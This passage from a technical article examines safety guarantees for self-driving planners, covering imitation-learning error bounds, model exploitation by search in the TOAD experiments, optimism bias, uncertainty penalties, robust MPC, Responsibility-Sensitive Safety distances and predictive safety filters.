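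Later theoretical results differ on how serious the problem is. According to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth without further assumptions, even if it can query the expert. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, get a much better result for ordinary imitation by changing the training loss to the logarithmic loss. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the shortfall in reward relative to the expert grows only linearly with the horizon, and not at all if the total reward has a fixed range. Their result requires the same policy at every step, which is how a real driving network works. With a separate policy for each step, the quadratic growth remains. The result also assumes that the network could represent the expert exactly.

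Foster and colleagues' approach relies on a measure of agreement that suits discrete choices, such as moves in a board game, but a network that outputs a steering angle will almost never match the expert's angle exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially with the horizon, even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves. The result covers any method that learns only from recordings and produces a smooth policy that is either deterministic or equally random everywhere.

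In their worst-case example, Simchowitz and colleagues got better results with a diffusion policy, and better still when the policy committed to several actions at a time. They also prove that simple imitation works if the expert's recordings are varied enough and the expert corrects deviations. Many current driving networks output whole trajectories, and some use diffusion, so the worst case doesn't apply to them, but that doesn't give them a guarantee.

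*Statistical testing* gives bounds that depend on neither an expert nor a world model. If a finished policy drives through $N$ independent test scenes without a collision, engineers can say with 95% confidence that its collision rate is below

$$1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

A thousand scenes without a collision suggest a collision rate below 0.3% per scene. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million collision-free scenes.

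Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, go further and compute a bound from the same environments in which they train. They start with a probability distribution $P_0$ over policies, chosen before training, and end with a trained distribution $P$. In a common form, the bound says that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$C(P) \;\le\; \hat C(P) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}$$

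The cost $C$ in new environments lies between 0 and 1, and $\hat C$ is the average cost in the $N$ training environments. The KL term measures how much training has changed the distribution, so it penalises policies tailored too closely to the training data. With 1,000 environments, a KL term of 10 and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound adds about 0.09 to the measured cost, which is far too coarse to bound the rate of rare crashes.

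Majumdar and colleagues demonstrated the method in simulation, including on reactive policies for avoiding obstacles. According to *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026), robotics researchers have since used such bounds to certify policies and to train them, with the bound as the objective.

The main assumption, which *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) states explicitly, is that new environments come from the same distribution as the sampled ones. A policy certified on quiet suburban streets is therefore not certified for a street market, where far more people step out from behind vans. The bound also applies only to the average over scenes, so it doesn't guarantee the outcome in any particular one.

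### Whether "no guarantee" is fair

The remark by Nachkov and colleagues is a fair description of an ordinary driving network. Training a network to imitate drivers produces no bound on its real performance, and few developers could state $\epsilon$ or $u$ for theirs. But the remark is misleading as a contrast with planning. A deep Q-network, which has no world model, also maximises its estimated reward, and a planner's guarantee implies nothing about real performance until someone supplies $e$. Nachkov and colleagues give no limit on the error of the predicted reward that their planner uses to choose.

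Lee and colleagues also prove a limit on what prediction can add. A planner computes its rollouts from the same observations that a reactive policy would receive, so the rollouts contain no new evidence about the world. The best possible rule that maps those observations directly to a choice is therefore at least as good as any planner. The theorem compares ideal rules and doesn't show that a network of realistic size can learn the best one. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that computing more when deciding can help a limited system get closer to it.

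A planner's one advantage here is that its bound applies to a single decision. If engineers knew the estimates beside this van were accurate to within 0.02, they could be sure the car had chosen correctly between options 0.05 apart, which a statistical test can't show. But someone has to establish the 0.02 for the candidates in that scene, including those no driver in the training data tried. Without that figure, engineers can still put the planner through the same test scenes as a reactive policy and get the same $3/N$.

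## What search does when the model is wrong

A planner keeps the candidate with the highest estimate, so it tends to pick candidates whose estimates are too high. Researchers call this *model exploitation*.

### Why the winner is overrated

Suppose a car has ten equally good ways to pass the van, and the planner's estimate for each is off by a random amount. The errors are independent and follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one point, so each candidate is as likely to be overrated as underrated. The planner picks the candidate with the highest estimate, and because all the candidates are equally good, that is the one with the most positive error. On average, the planner overrates its choice by 1.54 points with ten candidates, 2.51 with 100, and 3.24 with 1,000.

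The car loses nothing here because any choice would have been equally good. When the candidates differ, searching can help as long as the errors are about the same size for all of them. If the true values also have a standard deviation of one point, the planner's top choice out of 100 candidates scores 3.55 points above average, and its true value is 1.77 points above average, half the predicted gain.

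Search does harm when some candidates are both bad and hard to judge. A driving model may have seen thousands of cars pass a van at a steady speed and almost none mount the pavement. Suppose nine out of ten candidates are familiar manoeuvres worth 0 points, and the model estimates their value with a standard error of 0.1. The rest are unfamiliar manoeuvres worth −1, with a standard error of 1. If the planner picks the highest estimate from ten candidates, it chooses the unfamiliar one about one time in eight. With 100 candidates it chooses an unfamiliar one two times in three, and with 1,000 almost every time, so a more thorough search tends to choose a worse action, even though its estimated value is higher.

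Testing the model on ordinary recordings would hardly reveal this problem, because the model's errors are small for nine-tenths of the candidates, and unfamiliar manoeuvres are even rarer in recordings than among the candidates. The error bound for a planner's choice therefore has to cover every candidate.

### One search, three scorers

*Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest driving experiment on this problem. Many driving networks propose a set of trajectories, score each one and follow the one with the highest score. The researchers added a search, called TOAD, for trajectories that score even higher, then swapped the scorer while leaving the search unchanged.

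TOAD calculates only the car's own path, using a simple formula for how a vehicle moves when it accelerates and turns, and doesn't predict what other road users will do. A learned scorer then uses the sensor data, the car's own state and the route to rate the whole path. Search therefore can't exploit errors in a world model, because TOAD has none, but it can exploit errors in the scorer. A planner with both a world model and a learned scorer can be affected by errors in both.

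The search uses the cross-entropy method, starting from the trajectory that the original planner chose. In each round it generates 64 variants and keeps the best eight. It usually runs for five rounds and looks for the highest value of

$$J(u) = S(u) - \lambda_a \lVert u - u_{\text{base}} \rVert^2 - \lambda_c\, C(u)$$

Here $u$ is a sequence of accelerations and turning rates, $S$ is the learned score, and $C$ measures discomfort. The middle term penalises distance from the original choice $u_{\text{base}}$. This keeps the search in a *trust region*, a neighbourhood where the designers expect $S$ to be reliable.

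The main test used NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark built from recordings of real driving, which gives up to 100 points. A planner called DrivoR scored 54.6 without the search. Xu and colleagues also let the two other scorers simply re-rank DrivoR's existing proposals, without looking for new ones:

| Scorer | Re-ranking only | Search | Search with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR's own | 54.6 (no change) | 56.3 | not needed |
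| GTRS-A | 38.2 | 24.7 | 54.2 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 39.0 | 40.1 | 54.8 |

With the GTRS-A scorer, the search cut DrivoR's score by more than half. Re-ranking alone lowered it by 16.4 points, so the search caused only part of the drop. With SparseDriveV2, re-ranking accounts for the whole loss, and the search did slightly better than re-ranking alone. If a scorer misjudges unfamiliar trajectories, just using it to choose among them can do harm.

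Another planner, iPad, shows the effect of searching more clearly. It scored 34.7 on its own and 34.5 when the GTRS-A scorer re-ranked its proposals. When the search used GTRS-A to look for new trajectories, the score fell to 23.9. With DrivoR's scorer, the score rose to 49.8.

Xu and colleagues think the difference comes from how the scorers were trained. GTRS-A and SparseDriveV2 were trained on fixed lists of trajectories, so training never corrected their scores for other trajectories. DrivoR's scorer learned to rate trajectories that a network generated freely. This explanation is plausible, but it remains a hypothesis because it rests on only three scorers.

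Even the good scorer needed the trust region. On validation scenes, removing the penalty for leaving the original trajectory lowered DrivoR's score by 4.5 points and iPad's by 4.1. Quadrupling the minimum spread of turning rates in the search lowered their scores by 3.1 and 7.3 points, respectively.

The results for iPad peaked after five rounds of search and then declined, although the search was still optimising the same objective. Xu and colleagues attribute this to an imperfect match between the scorer and the benchmark. For example, the benchmark checks whether successive plans are consistent enough for a comfortable ride, which the scorer doesn't explicitly model. At least part of the decline may therefore come from an incomplete objective rather than from wrong estimates.

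After the search, the car takes the new trajectory only if its score, after the deduction for discomfort, is at least as high as the original's. TOAD is therefore guaranteed never to lower the estimated reward. But its benchmark score was lower than the original planner's in 21–35% of NAVSIM-v2 scenarios, depending on the planner, and in 18–28% of scenarios in the older NAVSIM-v1. Most of these losses were small and affected only progress, though in 5–17% of NAVSIM-v2 scenarios the score fell by more than a tenth of the full score. The severe failures included leaving the drivable area in narrow passages and coming too close to cars ahead or crossing traffic.

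The average still improved for all seven planners in the study, and the improvement held when the researchers repeated the search for four of them with different random numbers. A minor weakness of the test is that the validation scenes used to choose TOAD's settings overlap with the NAVSIM-v2 test scenes, though the benchmark's authors approved this. In HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator, the search raised DrivoR's driving score on three of four collections of scenes, in one case from 39.7 to 49.9. On the fourth, the score fell from 44.2 to 42.8 because the car drove more cautiously and completed less of its routes.

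The safeguards in the table are two rules. The search stops early if the scorer's confidence in the best candidates drops below 80% of its starting value, and the car accepts the new trajectory only if the original planner's own scorer also prefers it. The second rule helps if the two scorers make different mistakes, because the car then drives a bad trajectory only when both overrate it. With these rules, the weak scorers no longer did much harm, but they hardly helped either. Their results of 54.2 and 54.8 are about what DrivoR achieved without search.

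A search can also exploit an accurate scorer if the scorer rewards the wrong thing. Diehl, Sievernich and colleagues (2021), in *UMBRELLA*, tested a planner with a learned traffic model on recordings from a busy motorway. The planner earned an average reward of 1.718, compared with 1.463 for the human drivers in the recordings, but it crashed in 40% of its trials. Its whole advantage came from keeping to the middle of the lane, which earned it 0.902 and the humans 0.642. They scored about equally for keeping clear of other vehicles. The crash rate makes the planner look worse than it was, because the other cars replayed their recorded movements and couldn't brake for it when it left the human's path. Even so, the reward clearly didn't measure good driving very well.

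### Recorded driving contains few crashes

Recordings of human drivers rarely show a car keeping its speed towards a pedestrian, just as they rarely show one swerving onto the pavement. To rate the option of keeping speed, a world model has to predict what would happen.

Sun and colleagues begin training RaWMPC with a small set of recorded trips, about 10% of the training data. They set every event label to zero, including those for collisions, because none of these trips contains a violation. A network trained only on these labels would be an extreme case of the problem, since it would learn to predict no danger anywhere. In the three-step example beside the van, keeping speed would then have a cost of −8.75 and braking a cost of −5, so the car would drive on even with a pedestrian in front of it.

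RaWMPC then learns about danger by driving in a simulator. In each situation, the world model scores 50 random action sequences and the car executes one of them. Early in training, the car picks a sequence at random. By the end, it picks from the five best-scoring sequences 70% of the time and from the five worst-scoring 30% of the time, after the program has removed unrealistic ones. The car thus deliberately takes some actions that the model predicts will go badly, and the model learns from the results.

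The action sequences that the model rates well also correct its mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts that a swerve is safe, the car will sooner or later try it and crash in the simulator, and the crash becomes training data. The sequences it rates badly teach the model whether the actions it predicts to be dangerous really are. When Sun and colleagues left out the badly rated sequences, the driving score fell from 88.31 to 83.86. With purely random driving throughout, it was 70.41.

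More safe recordings didn't make up for this. Raising the share of recorded trips from 10% to 30% of a fixed amount of training data lowered the score from 88.31 to 86.95. Sun and colleagues argue that the extra recordings replaced hazardous experience. That makes sense, but a 1.36-point difference could also be chance.

This method has to be trained in simulation, because a developer can't send a real car towards pedestrians to improve its predictions. The model therefore learns how simulated pedestrians and drivers react, and Sun and colleagues leave the transfer to real roads for future work. RaWMPC also raises many false alarms, as its record on pedestrian warnings shows. Training on so many deliberate hazards may contribute, but no experiment in the paper isolates the cause.

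Hazard training also doesn't stop errors from accumulating during a rollout. RaWMPC scored 57.85 when it looked one step ahead, 74.98 with five steps and 88.31 with ten, but only 82.34 with fifteen. Sun and colleagues think the accumulated errors began to affect the candidates' ranking. The proposal network also has to get more steps right in a longer plan, which may account for some of the drop.

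### Other drivers who always give way

A model can also be right about what might happen and still mislead the planner, if the search picks a lucky outcome. Suppose a car wants to turn left across oncoming traffic. Four out of five oncoming drivers would slow down and let it pass, and the fifth would hit it. Turning successfully is worth 1 point, a collision −10, and waiting 0.5. On average, turning is worth

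$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-10) = -1.2$$

so the car should wait. But if the planner searches for the best complete future, it finds one in which the car turns and the oncoming driver brakes. That future scores 1 and beats waiting. The planner has chosen the other driver's behaviour along with its own. To avoid this *optimism bias*, it must first average over the other driver's possible reactions to each action and only then compare the actions.

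*Offline Learning for Stochastic Multi-Agent Planning in Autonomous Driving* (Villaflor, 2024) describes how drivers on a motorway may yield to a merging car, speed up or ignore it, depending partly on their driving style, which the merging car can't observe. In one of the paper's simulated tests, a car started changing lanes although a faster car was approaching from behind in the new lane, and the two collided.

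Reactive policies can have the same bias, even without a world model or a search. Li, Nie and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments*, explain how it arises in *decision transformers*, networks that learn which action goes with a given future return. While driving, the network receives a high target return and outputs a matching action. In the left-turn example, every recorded trip with a return of 1 includes a turn, so the network turns when given a target of 1. The trips in which the same turn ended in a crash have a return of −10, so they don't make the network less likely to turn when the target is 1.

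One remedy is to plan for the worst reaction that the model considers possible. SPLT, a planner that Villaflor developed with colleagues, works this way. Li and colleagues compared it with Trajectory Transformer, a planner that doesn't separate the effects of its own actions from luck, and with their own reactive policy, UNREST. In the simulated town where the systems had trained, the results were:

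| System | Infraction score (higher means fewer violations) | Share of route completed | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPLT | 73.9 | 36.7% | 57.8 |
| Trajectory Transformer | 63.6 | 78.4% | 58.3 |
| UNREST | 70.2 | 83.8% | 63.5 |

SPLT committed the fewest violations, but it often stood still. This probably explains some of its good infraction score, since a car that covers a third of its route has fewer chances to break a rule. Trajectory Transformer drove aggressively and, in an unfamiliar town, often misjudged the speed of the car ahead.

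UNREST is designed to be cautious only where chance affects the outcome. During training, two networks predict the future return, one with the latest state of the traffic and one without it. If the predictions differ a lot, something outside the car's control has changed the return it can expect. At such moments UNREST ignores the target return and imitates the expert in its training data, which is the simulator's autopilot. This keeps it from copying actions that earned high returns only by luck, but in uncertain situations, such as at junctions, its driving can be only as good as its imitation of the autopilot.

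### Traffic that ignores the car

Other road users respond to what the car does, and a model that ignores this can make the planner too cautious or not cautious enough. Villaflor tested a planner that couldn't predict how its own movements would affect other drivers. In a scene with dense traffic, it never tried to merge because it predicted that nobody would make room. A version that could predict their reactions moved in front of another car, and the driver behind let it in.

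The opposite mistake makes a car reckless. In most recordings of a successful merge, the car behind slows down a little. A model could learn that the car behind always slows down, and predict the same when the planner considers cutting in at the last moment. In an illustration by Villaflor, a slightly slower merge still succeeds because the car behind reacts, but a much slower one leaves that car no room to react and leads to a crash. The planner needs a model that can distinguish these cases.

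*ReactDrive* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a video model built for this purpose. The model takes 1.3 seconds of video and the car's planned path, predicts how the surrounding vehicles will move in response, and generates 4.8 seconds of video consistent with those movements. Many other video models learn how traffic responds only indirectly, by trying to reproduce recorded images. Others need someone to specify every vehicle's path in advance.

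Given the path the car had actually taken, ReactDrive reproduced the recorded movements of surrounding vehicles more closely than Cosmos3, the strongest competitor. Its average error was 9.6% smaller on one dataset and 25.5% smaller on another. Nobody knows how the other drivers would have reacted to a different path, so human viewers compared ReactDrive's videos with those of five other models. They found ReactDrive's traffic reactions more plausible in 96% of 623 comparisons.

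Wang and colleagues also report fewer apparent collisions with the component that predicts the other vehicles, in videos where the car makes a manoeuvre that it didn't make in the recording. The rate was 0.26% with the component and 0.45% without it. For lane changes, it was 0.48% and 0.90%. This evidence is ambiguous, because a model in which other vehicles always moved out of the car's way would also have a low collision rate, but would be dangerous to plan with.

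ReactDrive also predicts only one reaction for each planned path. It can't represent a driver who might or might not yield, so by itself it doesn't solve the left-turn problem. The researchers used it as a simulator and to generate training data, not to plan while driving. Training on its videos raised a reactive driving network's NAVSIM score from 83.8 to 85.1, while videos from Cosmos3 brought no improvement.

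Image quality is a poor guide to how well a world model predicts other vehicles' reactions. The version without the component for other vehicles scored slightly better on a standard measure of image quality (23.47 against 23.64, where lower is better), but its vehicles strayed further from their recorded movements.

### Penalising doubt and staying close to home

Hazard training is meant to improve the model's predictions. A designer can also accept that the model will be wrong in some situations and try to keep the planner out of them. This requires distinguishing *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of training data, from *aleatoric* uncertainty about what other people will do, which remains even with a very good model.

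An *uncertainty penalty* lowers the estimated reward where the epistemic uncertainty is high:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $u$ measures the uncertainty, and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the planner is. If the planner subtracts one standard error from every estimate in the earlier example with 100 candidates, it picks an unfamiliar manoeuvre about one time in seven instead of two times in three. But the penalty doesn't depend on whether the manoeuvre is bad. If swerving is the only way to avoid a pedestrian and the model has seldom seen a swerve, the planner still penalises the swerve.

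The planner also needs an estimate of the model's uncertainty. Designers often get one by training an *ensemble*, several networks that learn from the same data but start from different random weights. The networks' predictions tend to differ where data is scarce, but they can also all be wrong in the same way. If no recording shows a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, every network may predict an empty road, and the uncertainty penalty will be close to zero.

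UMBRELLA deals with both kinds of uncertainty. It uses an ensemble and simulates several ways the other drivers may behave, keeping each driving style fixed throughout a rollout. Diehl and colleagues compared it with MBOP, which used the same components except that its model predicted a single future. Such a model tends to average over the possibilities, so it may predict a driver who half yields, which no real driver does.

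They also tested a pessimistic version, UMBRELLA-P, which plans only with the member of the ensemble that predicts the lowest returns. The task was a left turn at a busy simulated junction, with 30 scenarios like those in the training data and 30 that began from unfamiliar positions:

| Planner | Familiar scenarios completed | Unfamiliar scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| UMBRELLA | 63% | 43% |
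| UMBRELLA-P | 50% | 53% |
| MBOP | 27% | 20% |

Imagining several futures helped in both familiar and unfamiliar scenarios. The evidence for pessimism is much weaker. UMBRELLA-P completed four fewer familiar scenarios than UMBRELLA and three more unfamiliar ones, which could easily be chance. This pattern makes sense, though, because UMBRELLA-P in effect assumes that everyone will refuse to give way, which wastes opportunities when the model is good but protects the car when the model is poor. An engineer who knew in advance which situation the car was in could switch between the two planners, but unfamiliar situations are difficult to recognise.

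On the motorway recordings, pessimism made the planner change lanes less often, and it completed 53% of its trials without a crash, compared with 60% for UMBRELLA. Diehl and colleagues suspect that cars from behind ran into it because it stayed in its lane. Real drivers might have braked, so the junction test is better evidence of how much caution hurts performance.

An uncertainty penalty can be applied during training to a policy that then drives by reacting. One such policy, MPUR, was the best learned system in the motorway test, with 70% of trials free of crashes. Its developers trained it using a world model and accounted for both kinds of uncertainty.

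Staying near a trained policy is another form of caution. TOAD's results show that it can work well, but it limits what the planner can find. UMBRELLA generates candidates by adding noise to the actions of a policy that imitates recorded drivers. Most of its rollouts were variations on a single manoeuvre, whereas a human driver would consider several. The recorded drivers at the junction were also aggressive and paid little attention to others, and the planner reproduced some of this behaviour.

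### Driving in the rain after training in the sun

When a system trained only on sunny scenes drives in rain, the whole scene looks unfamiliar, not just a few of the candidates. Sun and colleagues trained four systems twice, once on sunny and rainy scenes and once on sunny scenes only, and tested them all in rain. RaWMPC and WoTE use a world model to rate candidates while they drive. The other two, LAW and SimLingo, react. LAW uses a world model only to assist training, and SimLingo is a large vision-language model that learned to drive by imitation.

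| System | Driving score with rain in training | Without rain in training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaWMPC | 53.67 | 41.36 | 23% |
| WoTE | 36.54 | 28.65 | 22% |
| SimLingo | 51.69 | 33.49 | 35% |
| LAW | 34.54 | 23.58 | 32% |

RaWMPC led SimLingo by only two points when the training data included rain, but by almost eight when it didn't. Sun and colleagues conclude that imitation depends heavily on having seen similar conditions, while learning about risk carries over better. WoTE doesn't fit this explanation, because it also learned by imitation but lost the smallest share of its score.

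The table is consistent with the idea that comparing predicted consequences makes a car more robust, but it can't establish this because the four systems differ in many other ways. RaWMPC's designers also ran the comparison themselves. None of the systems drove well. Even RaWMPC successfully completed only 10.8% of the rainy scenarios after training in sunny weather, and 15.0% after training with rain.

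Rain can affect a planner before the search begins. If the vision network misses a car ahead, every rollout starts from a scene without that car, and comparing more candidates doesn't restore it. Sun and colleagues show a scene in which LAW failed to recognise the vehicle in front and drove into it. A planner that missed the vehicle could have hit it too, and its record would have looked reassuring, as it does with a hidden pedestrian.

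This makes it hard to say which kind of system fails more visibly. In the junction test, the policy that only imitated recorded drivers completed none of its 60 scenarios because it never set off again after stopping. That failure is obvious from outside the car, as is SPLT's tendency to stand still. A passenger would have much less warning of a lane change made without hesitation in front of a faster car, whether a planner or a reactive policy had chosen it.

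One advantage of a planner is that engineers can have its predictions checked while it drives. If the model predicts that the car ahead will be 20 metres away in half a second and it turns out to be 12 metres away, something is wrong, and the system can slow down before the error matters. A policy that outputs only a trajectory makes no such prediction about other road users, but engineers can add a separate warning system, such as the predictor in UNREST that flags uncertain situations. The rain test compares only driving scores, so it doesn't show whether checking RaWMPC's predictions would have triggered an alarm earlier than a warning system attached to SimLingo.

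The chosen plan's predicted score is a poor warning of model error by itself, because a swerve the model overrates can score higher in the log than a stop it rates correctly. Engineers also have to check the accuracy of these scores on chosen plans only, since the average over all candidates overstates it.

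## Safety guarantees and the assumptions they rest on

A planner that trades risk against progress, like the one that drives on past the van at a 40% risk, will accept almost any danger for enough progress. A higher collision weight only raises the price. A *constraint* removes the trade altogether. It divides the possible states into permitted and forbidden ones, and the planner may choose only among plans that stay within the permitted set $\mathbb{X}$:

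$$\min_{a} \; C(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_i \in \mathbb{X} \;\text{ at every step } i$$

Here $C$ is the cost of plan $a$, and $\mathbb{X}$ might contain every state in which the car touches nobody.

When outcomes depend partly on chance, engineers can rarely rule out safety violations entirely, so they usually limit their probability. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) defines a system as safe at level $p_S$ if the probability that it stays within its limits at all times is at least $p_S$. Many methods for safe reinforcement learning give weaker guarantees, for example that the system will respect its limits on average. Requiring safety at all times matters for a car because small risks accumulate over many decisions. If each decision carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of a violation and the car makes ten decisions a second,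 the chance of at least one violation in an hour is about 3.5%.

A constraint is also useless once every option breaks it. A car travelling at 10 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 6.25 metres to stop. If a pedestrian stands 5 metres ahead and the car can't swerve, the planner has no permitted plan left, so it has to avoid getting into that position in the first place.

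### Always keeping a way to stop

Control engineers call a planner *recursively feasible* if finding a permitted plan now ensures that it will find another at the next step. They usually achieve this by requiring every plan to end in a *terminal safe set*, a set of states within which the system can safely stay indefinitely. For a car on a quiet street, the obvious choice is the set of states in which the car is stopped.

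Suppose the car is 12 metres from a fallen tree, travels at 10 metres per second and plans every half second. It can hold its speed for one step and then brake to a stop, because that takes 5 + 6.25 = 11.25 metres. After that step, 7 metres are left. Holding speed for another step and then braking would again take 11.25 metres, so the planner rules it out. The car instead follows the rest of its old plan and brakes immediately, which takes only 6.25 metres.

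Let $a_0, a_1, \dots, a_{N-1}$ be a permitted plan that ends in the terminal safe set. After the car has executed $a_0$, the remaining actions $a_1, \dots, a_{N-1}$ still lead there without breaking a constraint. The planner can then complete the plan by adding one action that keeps the car in the set. This works at every step, so one permitted plan at the start guarantees that a permitted plan exists at every later step.

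A plan that doesn't have to end at a standstill can look safe and still leave the car unable to avoid a crash. For example, a car that is 10.5 metres from the tree and plans one second ahead can hold its speed for the whole second without hitting anything. But after half a second, it has 5.5 metres left and can no longer stop in time. Requiring the plan to end at a standstill would have made the car brake at once. RaWMPC's cost function contains no such requirement.

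The proof assumes that the world behaves as the model predicts between one plan and the next. If the tree were a pedestrian walking towards the car, the old plan might no longer be safe. The proof also assumes that the terminal state is safe, but a car stopped on a motorway or a level crossing is not.

### Leaving room for errors

*Robust MPC* makes the same argument hold when the model is slightly wrong. The planner holds its predictions to tighter limits than the real ones, and the margin grows with each step of the plan. It has to grow because the fourth step of one plan becomes the third step of the next, and by then the car has drifted a little from its prediction. The extra room at the fourth step can absorb that drift.

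Wabersich and Zeilinger shrink the permitted range at step $i$ by a fraction

$$\epsilon_i = \epsilon\,\frac{1-\sqrt{\rho^{\,i}}}{1-\sqrt{\rho}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the margin at the first step and $\rho$, a number between 0 and 1, describes how quickly the controller can correct a deviation. A smaller $\rho$ means faster correction and smaller margins. In their experiment, $\epsilon$ is 0.02 and $\rho$ is 0.99, so the range shrinks by 2% at the first step and by 38% at the twentieth. With these settings, a plan of 58 steps would have no room left at its end. Large margins also make a car timid. For the car 12 metres from the tree, a single metre of margin at the end of the plan would rule out holding speed for another half second.

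Their theorem states that any choice of margins can absorb model error up to some size. If the error stays below that size at all times with probability $p_S$, and a permitted plan exists at the start, the system stays within its limits with probability $p_S$. The theorem assumes this bound on the error, which still has to be shown separately.

The theorem also requires that the controller can correct deviations. The controller can steer the car back if it drifts 20 centimetres to the left of its plan, but it has no control over a pedestrian who steps into the road when the model predicted they would wait. Engineers can widen the error bound to cover both waiting and stepping out, but then the car has to slow down for every pedestrian near the kerb.

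This limits how much support Nachkov and colleagues can draw for "potentially safer" from the article they cite on robust MPC, *Robust Constrained Learning-based NMPC enabling reliable mobile robot path tracking* (Ostafew, Schoellig and Barfoot, 2016). Ostafew and colleagues tested their method on a 900-kilogram robot that repeated off-road paths at up to 2 metres per second. The constraints represented solid obstacles, or how far the robot could stray before it lost track of its position. Accurate models of off-road driving are generally not available, and a controller that assumes a fixed amount of uncertainty tends to be too cautious, so their method learns as the robot drives.

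The approach suits a robot that covers the same ground repeatedly, because it can measure how far it slid on a slope and allow for that next time. A car that passes a hundred vans learns little about whether a person is behind the next one. The car is also faster, and at 10 metres per second it needs 25 times the robot's stopping distance at the same deceleration. Wabersich and Zeilinger list the work among methods that have worked well in practice, but say that such methods typically lack rigorous guarantees, are overly conservative, or apply only to a narrow class of systems.

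### The distance to the car in front

Traffic needs assumptions about people, and Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, write some of them down. They worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and call their rules *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS). Its simplest rule gives the distance a car must keep from the one ahead:

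$$d_{\min} = \Big[\, v_r\,\tau + \tfrac12 a_{\text{acc}}\,\tau^2 + \frac{(v_r + a_{\text{acc}}\,\tau)^2}{2\,b_{\text{own}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\text{lead}}} \Big]_+$$

The speeds of the rear and front cars are $v_r$ and $v_f$, and $\tau$ is the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the front car brakes at $b_{\text{lead}}$ while the rear car accelerates at $a_{\text{acc}}$ until it responds and then brakes at only $b_{\text{own}}$. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

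Take two cars at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, and braking of 4 for the rear car and 8 for the front car. During the response time, the rear car covers 10 + 0.375 metres and reaches 21.5 metres per second. It then needs 57.8 metres to stop, while the front car needs 25. The required distance is

$$10 + 0.375 + 57.8 - 25 \approx 43.2 \text{ metres}$$

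If the front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops within 20 metres and the required distance becomes 48.2 metres. A car that kept only 43.2 metres could run into it at about 6 metres per second, but only if the rear car also responds as badly as the formula allows. If the rear car braked at 8 m/s² after its response time, it would stop well short of the front car.

The proof that a car obeying this rule never hits the one in front resembles the argument about the fallen tree. As long as the distance is sufficient, no collision can happen. When it becomes too short, the car brakes, and by the definition of $d_{\min}$ it stops or regains a safe distance before reaching the car in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked proof of the rule for driving along a lane, and uses monitors derived from the formal model to check whether simulated cars behave as the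 model assumes.

A checked proof confirms the logic but not the value assumed for $b_{\text{lead}}$. The rear car can't determine how hard the car ahead is able to brake. Assuming that the car ahead could stop instantly would be safest, but it would raise the distance in the example to 68.2 metres and make normal traffic impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set these numbers, because they determine what a driver may assume about everyone else.

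These guarantees also don't rule out every crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop its neighbours from driving into it, and could avoid that risk only by staying off the road. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) guarantees that the car will not cause an accident, which depends on how blame is defined. For example, if a pedestrian walks out against a red light when the car is too close to stop, the car isn't to blame.

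RSS requires a car to allow for people it can't see, except in situations that count as unreasonable, such as a pedestrian darting out from behind a parked car. A car could therefore hit the pedestrian beside the van without breaking a rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make such exceptions because a car that allowed for everything would barely move. If someone could step into its path at the van's front corner at any moment, a car with a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 8 metres per second squared would have to slow to 5.8 metres per second when it was 5 metres from that corner, and to 1.7, a walking pace, at 1 metre.

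### A filter in front of any driver

Engineers don't have to build these rules into the component that drives. A *safety filter* takes the action that a policy, planner or person proposes and changes it only if necessary. In Wabersich and Zeilinger's *predictive safety filter*, the program searches for a plan that starts as close as possible to the proposed action $u_L$ and ends in the terminal safe set $\mathcal{S}$:

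$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_L - u_0\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_i \in \mathbb{X}, \;\; x_N \in \mathcal{S}$$

If a permitted plan can begin with $u_L$, the filter executes $u_L$. Otherwise, it executes the action closest to $u_L$ from which the system can still reach safety. If the filter finds no new plan, it follows the rest of its last plan. Recursive feasibility guarantees that the rest of that plan is still valid.

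Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to swing from hanging down to standing upright without overshooting by more than 5 degrees. The model started with data only from around the bottom position. With the filter, the learning program succeeded after eight attempts, which took 30 simulated seconds, and never broke a limit. It did break a limit when it ran without the filter. The pendulum is much simpler than driving on a street, since it has only two state variables and no other moving objects to avoid.

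The filter needs only the proposed action, so it doesn't matter how that action was chosen. Wabersich and Zeilinger write that it could guard a learned driving policy or a student driver. RSS also doesn't depend on how a car is built. A reactive policy behind a filter therefore gets the same safety guarantee as a planner behind it. Planning alone provides no guarantee without constraints, a terminal safe set and an error bound.

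Because the filter is separate from the network behind it, a proof about the filter remains valid when developers retrain the network. Road testing lacks this advantage. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that it would take about 30 billion miles of road testing alone to show that a system causes fewer than one fatality in a billion hours, and that testing would have to start again after a change to the software. The filter's task is also easier than driving well, because it has to check whether the car can still stop but doesn't have to assess comfort or progress.

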